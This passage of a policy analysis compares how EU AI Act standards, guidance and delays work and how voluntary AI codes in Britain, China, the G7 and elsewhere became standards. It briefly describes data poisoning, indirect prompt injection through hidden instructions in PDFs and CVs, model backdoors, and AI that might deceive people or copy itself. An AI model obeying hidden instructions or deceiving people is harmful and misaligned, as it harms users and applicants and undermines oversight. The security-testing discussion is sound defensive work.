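| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after that confirmation, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

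The main argument for a movable date is that it is fairer to companies, which do not control when CEN and CENELEC finish the standards. Small companies are the least able to work out the law for themselves. SMEunited wanted the dates to depend on both standards and official guidance. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, also supported the link. The telecoms associations Connect Europe and GSMA wanted a full year between the standards being ready and the rules taking effect.

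The argument for fixed dates is that companies can plan for them. Under the Commission's proposal, a provider of hiring software might have had only six months' notice before the rules started. CCIA Europe asked for the two dates that became law. At a meeting in February 2026, government representatives called for a quick agreement to give the market "certainty and predictability" (Council of the EU, 2026).

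A movable date could also have given companies that wanted to delay the rules a reason to slow work on the standards. These companies have employees on the committee that writes the standards, and any objection that slowed a draft might have postponed the law as well. The Commission's proposal set latest possible dates, which would have limited this problem.

The link would probably have made little difference to the first date. To start the rules for hiring software before 2 December 2027, the Commission would have had to confirm by early June 2027 that enough support was available. CEN-CENELEC expects to publish the standards on risk management and logging only that spring, and those on bias and datasets are likely to take longer. The Commission could have started the rules earlier only by deciding that guidance or other documents were enough without the full set of standards.

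Under the final law, the duties apply on the fixed dates even if standards are still missing. According to the recitals, the Commission should have support in place in time, but they do not provide for another delay if it fails to do so.

The consumer organisation BEUC was concerned about the postponement, and many of the NGOs and citizens who answered the Commission's consultation disputed the need for one. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, but it did not carry out a separate impact assessment of the proposal.

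The harm to the public may outlast the delay, because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. If one unit is sold before the deadline, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it unchanged for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The delay gave companies 16 more months to bring listed systems onto the market under this exemption.

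*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the EU used the Omnibus to gain time without fixing excessive demands on high-risk systems. That is a fair description of the postponement, since Article 9 still requires residual risk to be "acceptable" without defining the term. But the standards committee did need time. Whether the delay was worthwhile depends mostly on whether the standards arrive before December 2027.

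The Omnibus, which delayed the rules for hiring software and other listed uses, took effect on 27 July 2026, only six days before those rules were due to apply. Companies that had gambled on a delay were better off than those that had spent money early to prepare for August.

### Common specifications

Common specifications would help companies more than a delay would, because following them brings a presumption of conformity. Article 41 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission write them under two conditions. First, the Commission must have requested a standard, and the standards bodies must have refused, delivered it late or written it inadequately, for instance by giving too little attention to fundamental rights. Second, there must be no cited standard on the subject and none expected within a reasonable period.

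The missed deadline of August 2026 seems to satisfy the first condition for most of the high-risk standards. The second is harder to meet because the drafts on risk management and logging are well advanced. If one of them failed its vote in 2027, the Commission would have a much stronger case for writing a replacement.

The Commission cannot use Article 41 for general-purpose models because it decided to test the Code first and has never requested a standard for them. It has a separate power to write common rules for these models if it finds the Code inadequate, but so far it has found the Code adequate.

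The Commission would draft the specifications, consult the Act's advisory forum of companies and civil society groups, and put the text to a committee of member states. A provider could still use another method but would have to justify it as at least equivalent. Once the Commission cited a harmonised standard, it would have to repeal any specifications that overlapped with it.

This procedure is more democratic than relying on JTC 21, since public authorities would decide how much risk is acceptable and could be held to account for that decision. They might also be more willing to set limits. For example, the Commission's common specifications for certain medical tests, including HIV tests, contain minimum performance figures.

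However, there is no reference for a fair hiring tool as clear as the samples of known status that a laboratory can use to check an HIV test. The Commission would also need technical expertise found mostly in companies, and its rules might differ from international standards.

### Official guidance

Guidance is simpler to produce because the Commission needs neither expert consensus nor a vote in Parliament, but guidance can still be late. The February 2026 newsletter that counted the Code's signatories also reported a delay to the guidelines on high-risk systems.

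The Omnibus sets deadlines for some of the guidance. By 1 August 2027 the Commission must explain how companies can combine the AI Act's requirements with those of other product laws. By 2 September 2027 it must publish guidance on monitoring a system after sale, including a template for the monitoring plan. A provider of hiring software would then have three months to adapt its plan before the rules apply. The Commission is also consulting until 15 January 2027 on a template for organisations that must assess how their use of a high-risk system affects fundamental rights.

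A company that follows guidance gets no presumption of conformity, and the Court of Justice can interpret the law differently. The guidance's usefulness also depends on who supervises the company. The Omnibus gives the AI Office sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and the AI Office is part of the European Commission, which wrote the guidance. A start-up that builds its hiring tool on another company's model normally answers to a national authority, which could interpret the same article more strictly.

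## How voluntary codes have become standards outside the AI Act

A British code of practice on the security of AI became a European Standard in ten months, less than a third of the time CEN and CENELEC needed for the first AI Act standard. China turned committee guidance on generative AI into a national standard in 14 months. The G7's code for developers of advanced AI still has no standard of its own after 37 months, nor do the safety commitments that companies made in Seoul after 30 months.

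In both of the fast cases, but none of the slow ones, someone brought the standards body a nearly finished text and wanted it adopted.

### From a British code to a European Standard

The British text began as advisory guidelines for developing AI securely, which the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's technical authority on cyber security, published in November 2023. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) then drafted a code on threats that ordinary software does not face. These include data poisoning, in which an attacker plants malicious material in a model's training data, and indirect prompt injection, in which a document the model reads contains hidden instructions.

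DSIT consulted on the draft from 15 May to 9 August 2024. The NCSC slide deck *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard* reports 12 workshops and 123 responses, with 80% in favour of the approach and 11% against. Respondents mostly wanted more help putting the code into practice. In its response, the UK government also recorded doubts about whether the market had enough people with the necessary skills.

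DSIT added a principle on disposing of data and models, and commissioned a security specialist, John Sotiropoulos, to write an implementation guide. The UK government published the resulting *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) on 31 January. The code was voluntary, but it was prepared for a standards body and used "shall" and "should" as standards do. The UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) page already listed the numbers of the two ETSI documents that the code and the guide would become.

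ETSI's committee on securing AI completed the technical specification TS 104 223 on 15 April 2025, 74 days after the code came out (ETSI, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, catalogue entry, 2025). The guide followed in May as TR 104 128.

An ETSI committee can approve a technical specification on its own, but a European Standard also needs the support of national standards bodies. These bodies considered the text in a single procedure from 8 September to 8 December 2025, and ETSI adopted it on the last day as EN 304 223. The standard kept the specification's title, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

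The code's substance hardly changed when it became a European Standard. The standard has the same 13 principles, and it explains that it covers end-users because "the voluntary Code has placed expectations on Developers" and others. It also repeats the code's definition of "affected entities" as people and technologies that AI systems do *not* directly affect, where the drafters presumably meant "indirectly affect". The repeated error suggests that the reviewers at ETSI and in the national bodies mostly accepted the text as they found it.

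The European Standard corrected one serious fault in the April specification, which had listed 21 documents as necessary for applying it, including guides by Google and Cisco, a beta version of OpenAI's safety framework and a superseded draft from NIST. Read literally, that list required a company to apply all 21 documents in order to comply. The European Standard lists the same documents as optional reading and has no normative references. It also explains that a "developer" can be a provider under the AI Act and a "system operator" can be a deployer.

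### One principle in three texts

Principle 9, on testing, shows how little the wording changed. The table gives its main provisions, with chatbot examples from ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

| Provision in the code, the specification and the standard | Strength in all three | Example for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Developers test every model, application and system they release, as part of a security assessment | Required | Check whether instructions hidden in an uploaded PDF can control it |
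| Organisations that deploy a system test it first, with the developer's support | Required | Run automated tests of accuracy, performance under load and common attacks |
| Both use independent testers with relevant skills | Recommended | Hire accredited penetration testers |

All three texts also recommend that developers share their findings with the organisations deploying the system. They differ only in which releases must be tested. The code and the European Standard require tests of models released "to System Operators and/or End-users", while the guide quotes the specification without those words. If the quotation is exact, the testing duty was slightly wider for eight months and then returned to its original scope.

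An assessor can use Principle 9 to check that a test took place. The principle does not specify how many attacks to try, how many may succeed, or whether a bad result should stop the release. A developer could find that a hidden instruction takes over its chatbot, record the result and still satisfy Principle 9. Other principles would also require the developer to design the system to withstand attacks and to tell operators about threats it cannot resolve, but they set no pass mark either.

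ETSI (2025) advertised the specification as containing 72 "trackable" items. The European Standard also has 72 provisions. Of these, 49 include at least one requirement and 23 contain only recommendations. Testing and human oversight are among the subjects with a smaller share of binding provisions. To comply, a company must meet two of the six provisions on testing and only one of the five on human responsibility.

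Some requirements are easy to check. Developers must publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities and release cryptographic hashes of the model components they share, which let recipients check whether anyone has altered the files. Other requirements are harder to check. For example, an assessor must judge what counts as "proportionate protections" for confidential model weights, just as they must judge what counts as "acceptable" risk under the AI Act.

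A further ETSI document, TS 104 216, gives guidance on assessing whether a system conforms to EN 304 223. It was still in development when Wired-Gov published news of the standard in January 2026. ETSI (2026) also announced a report that would apply the principles to generative AI, with more prescriptive specifications where necessary.

### What force the European Standard has

National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish EN 304 223 as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standards. This gives it a wider reach than the British code, but companies can still ignore it.

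ETSI's standard, EN 304 223, brings no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Estonia's catalogue entry for it lists no EU directive or regulation that it supports. The Commission sent its request for AI standards to CEN and CENELEC, whose own cybersecurity standard for Article 15 is unfinished. In the meantime, a provider of hiring software could use EN 304 223 as evidence of good practice, but would still have to justify relying on it.

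The NCSC slides mention plans to consult CEN, CENELEC and ISO/IEC to align the European version with the AI Act. The alignment is poor in one respect. EN 304 223 lets operators take cost into account and choose security controls "in line with their corporate risk tolerance", whereas the AI Act defines risk by harm. For example, if applicants can move up an AI system's ranking by hiding instructions in their CVs, the employer may lose little, while better-qualified applicants lose a chance of a job. An employer with a high tolerance for its own losses might leave the weakness in place.

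EN 304 223 may have more influence through contracts than through law. It requires developers and operators to investigate any outside provider they work with, and recommends that they make sure the provider follows the standard. A large customer that adopts it can therefore pass it on to many suppliers. The British government has promised to update its code to match the ETSI text, so a company should eventually be able to follow either.

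### TC260 and China's national standard

In China, unlike in Britain, the initial guidance already supported a binding rule. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment for some services offered to the public. SESEC, a project that monitors Chinese standards on behalf of European organisations, describes the guidance, which came after the Measures, as setting a clear standard for that assessment.

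The guidance came from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, which released a draft of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* for comment in October 2023 and the final version on 29 February 2024. The final version was a technical document and not yet a national standard, but companies registering a service with the authorities were to assess themselves against it and submit the report.

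Work on the national standard began almost at once. SESEC reported that on 28 April 2024 the committee's secretariat invited companies to join pilot trials of three generative AI standards. The draft of the main standard was open for comment until 22 July (Geopolitechs, 2024, *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?*). The authorities issued the final text, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) (GB/T 45654), on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November.

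The committee kept the structure and many of the sentences, but it changed more than ETSI did.

| Subject | Guidance of February 2024 | National standard of April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data sources | Reject a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy" | Same limit |
| Model outputs | At least 90% free of 31 listed risks | Same limit |
| Test methods and question banks | Part of the main text | In an appendix for reference |
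| Users who keep entering banned content | Act after three times in a row or five in a day | Provider sets and announces the number |
| Services built on another company's model | Use only a model registered with the authorities | No such clause in the main text |
| AI that might deceive people or copy itself | Pay close attention and exercise caution | No such clause in the main text |
| Backdoors hidden in a model | No specific clause | Inspect regularly and remove them |

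The 2024 guidance sets numerical limits, whereas the European drafts on risk management and quality management mostly leave these to the provider. The limits are fairly lenient. A company draws at least 1,000 questions from its test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be free of the listed risks. A model whose true rate was 89% would pass this test about one time in six. To be 95% confident that the true rate was above 90%, the company would need a rate of about 91.6% in the sample.

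Companies build the question bank themselves, within rules on its size and coverage, and may carry out the assessment themselves. The guidance therefore sets the passing scores but leaves companies much of the control over how hard the questions are. A model cannot pass by refusing every question, because it must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer and at most 5% of a sample it should answer.

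China could set numbers partly because the state had already decided which content was unacceptable. The 31 risks begin with incitement to subvert state power and include discrimination, infringement of intellectual property and invasion of privacy. They do not include help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model, which are central to the Seoul commitments. The 2024 guidance mentioned both dangers in a general paragraph, without a test for either. When the guidance became a national standard, that paragraph was dropped from the main text.

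### What made the Chinese standard quick

The committee had a complete document that companies were already using, and it could rely on many of the same drafters. More than half of the 41 organisations that drafted the national standard, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and several state institutes, had also worked on the guidance. Yao Xiangzhen is listed first among the individual drafters of both.

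The government also wanted standards. A national plan, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), set a target of at least 50 new national and industry standards for AI by 2026. The regulator needed a common basis for judging the reports that companies submitted.

GB/T 45654 is formally voluntary. A commercial catalogue's entry for *Cybersecurity technology* (2025) classes it as a "recommended" national standard. But a company that has to register its service would be unwise to ignore it, since its introduction lists registration, testing and evaluation as its purposes. CSET's translators question how enforceable its stricter parts are, given the intense competition between Chinese developers.

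### The Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments

The G7 countries published the Hiroshima Process code of conduct on 30 October 2023. It asks organisations developing advanced AI to take eleven kinds of action, such as testing models before release, reporting incidents and investing in security. Another is to help develop international technical standards and adopt them where appropriate.

The G7 code has entered a standard only as a background reference. ETSI cites it as a source for five of the 13 principles in the European Standard EN 304 223, including those on testing and on monitoring a system's behaviour. Anyone who follows the standard will therefore do part of what the G7 asked on security. The standard does not cover the code's other subjects, such as research into risks to society.

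The G7 chose disclosure as its main follow-up to its code. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a questionnaire in which companies can report how they apply the code. Readers can compare the answers, but each company describes its practice in its own terms, and nobody certifies that the description is accurate.

Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments with 16 companies at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Each company promised to publish a safety framework and to define thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

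That last promise is stronger than anything in EN 304 223, but each company sets its own thresholds. A committee writing a standard for it would have to decide which dangers need a threshold, how to measure a model against that threshold and how much evidence is enough. The companies could sign in May 2024 because the text left these questions open.

### What ISO/IEC and the Frontier Model Forum have contributed

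SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, has published standards that a developer could use for parts of either text. They define terms, give guidance on managing AI risks and, since 2025, cover how to assess a system's possible effects on people and society. The best known is ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard. The committee has also been developing a series on testing, with a planned part on red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system.

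These standards are written for almost any organisation that uses AI, from a bank to a hospital. That breadth helps SC 42's national members agree, but it makes them a poor match for the Seoul commitments, which concern a few companies and dangers that most users of AI will never have to assess. A developer could comply with all the published standards named here without stating at what point a model would be too dangerous to release.

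The Frontier Model Forum's strengths and weaknesses are the opposite of SC 42's. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry association in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its reports cover the subjects that SC 42 leaves out. In 2025 it published technical reports on dangerous capability assessment, risk thresholds, safeguards and third-party assessment.

The reports describe methods that the organisation's members use or consider promising, and someone drafting a standard could take definitions and procedures from them. But the reports have not been through a public enquiry, and the organisation that writes them is controlled by the companies they concern. They also describe a range of practices, whereas a standard would have to choose one. If someone turned the reports into clauses, a recognised standards body could then put them through its own procedure,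 much as ETSI did with the British code.

### NIST's framework, zero drafts and work on agents

The United States has relied on guidance from NIST, which published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, about 18 months after first requesting public comments. The framework groups an organisation's work under four headings: governing that work, mapping the context and risks, measuring the risks, and managing them. It does not prescribe how much risk an organisation may accept.

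Others could use NIST's framework without NIST first taking it to a standards body. EN 304 223, for example, cites it among the sources for its principle on training and awareness. But guidance of this kind has no conformity clauses, so an organisation that reports following it may have done very little or a great deal.

In 2025 NIST began a pilot project to get more of its work into formal standards. NIST collects ideas from the public, writes an outline and then a preliminary text called a "zero draft", and offers the draft to a standards body. The body's members can change it as they like, and they still vote on it as usual. NIST released outlines for two zero drafts in 2025, one on testing and evaluation and one on documenting datasets and models.

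Zero drafts address the stage where JTC 21 lost the most time, which was preparing a draft for public enquiry. A zero draft could save a committee much of the work of writing a first text, though it cannot shorten the enquiry or settle a dispute between members. It also lets people comment who could never afford to attend the committee. However, an early text from a powerful agency could fix choices that members would otherwise have debated.

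In 2026 NIST has extended its work to AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software. In January its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for information on securing agents, and in February it started an initiative to support industry-led agent standards, open protocols, and research into agents' security and identity. For instance, the operator of a website or a company database needs to know whose agent is making a request and what that person has allowed it to do. Agreement on such questions may come sooner than agreement on an acceptable level of catastrophic risk, because they are closer to the questions that earlier internet standards dealt with.

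### California's SB 53

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, gives voluntary standards some legal weight without choosing particular ones. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

Such a developer must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how the company incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. The developer must then comply with the framework. A violation can cost up to $1 million, and the state's attorney general enforces the law.

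If a company writes in its framework that it tests every model as EN 304 223 requires, it could break Californian law by skipping the tests, even though the standard itself remains voluntary. If it writes only that it "considers" relevant standards, the state has much less to enforce. The law therefore gives companies an incentive to promise less in their frameworks.

SB 53 also offers no equivalent of the EU's presumption of conformity, so it gives companies less reason to help write a standard. Its main benefit may be the information it provides, because a standards body will know where to begin if several developers name the same document in their frameworks.

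### Comparing the speeds

The table measures time from the publication of the voluntary text or guidance. EN 18286 was not based on such a text, so its count starts with the Commission's request. For the two cases without a standard, the count ends in early December 2026.

| Starting point | Result | Months | Force of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| British code, 31 January 2025 | TS 104 223, 15 April 2025 | 2.5 | Voluntary |
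| British code, 31 January 2025 | EN 304 223, 8 December 2025 | 10 | Voluntary; national bodies must adopt it |
| TC260 guidance, 29 February 2024 | GB/T 45654, 25 April 2025 | 14 | Voluntary in form, but supports compulsory registration |
| Hiroshima code, 30 October 2023 | No standard of its own | 37 so far | None |
| Seoul commitments, 21 May 2024 | No standard of its own | 30 so far | None |
| Commission's request, 22 May 2023 | EN 18286 approved, 11 June 2026 | 37 | Voluntary; presumption of conformity since citation |

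The table's starting point makes the quick cases look faster than they were, because much of the work that a standards committee would normally do had already happened by then. The British text took 19 months from its first public draft to become a European Standard, and the Chinese one took about 18.

JTC 21's EN 18286 took 32 weeks from the start of its public enquiry to approval, even though it failed its first vote. The British code took 44 weeks from publication to adoption as a European Standard. The periods are not quite equivalent, because JTC 21's experts had already agreed their draft among themselves. Still, the comparison makes JTC 21 look less slow and suggests that European procedure is not the main obstacle once a complete text exists.

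### Mature content, a single sponsor or low stakes

Mature content is the explanation that best fits the evidence on which codes became standards, if "mature" means that the text had finished clauses. The British code and the Chinese guidance had such clauses, while the Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments had political agreement but no clauses that a committee could adopt. The science did not have to be settled. EN 304 223 avoids most questions of measurement by requiring tests without setting the results they must reach, and TC260 chose numerical thresholds without showing that they separate safe services from dangerous ones.

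Having a single sponsor also seems to matter. DSIT paid for the guide, ran the consultation with NCSC's help and took the documents to ETSI. In China, the committee that wrote the guidance also managed the national standard. No single body has comparable responsibility for the Hiroshima code, which belongs to seven governments and the EU, or for the Seoul commitments, which belong to the companies that made them.

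The codes that became standards quickly had a sponsor that already had a text and wanted a standards body to adopt it. The European Commission sponsored the AI Act standards, set deadlines and sent officials to the meetings, but it had no draft to hand over. NIST had a sponsor's resources and a finished framework, but for years it saw little need to turn the framework into a formal standard.

Low legal stakes only partly explain why some voluntary codes have become standards and others have not. They probably helped in the British case, since companies had little reason to fight over clauses that brought neither penalties nor legal protection. European standards that are not meant for citation also tend to take less time to draft. But the Chinese standard was finished quickly even though companies need to satisfy the authorities, and the Hiroshima and Seoul texts have not become standards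 even though they have hardly any legal consequences.

The Chinese exception may depend on politics. Companies have less to gain from prolonging an argument in committee when the state has already decided what is unacceptable. In Europe, with the same stakes, every interested party has a reason to object and a procedure for doing so. There are too few cases to separate these influences with much confidence.

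A sponsor could probably repeat the British approach for the procedural parts of the Seoul commitments, such as what a safety framework must contain, who reviews it and how a company records its tests. The Forum's reports and the GPAI Code's safety chapter already contain much of the material. But the companies have not agreed on thresholds, so there is no text on them to submit to a standards body.
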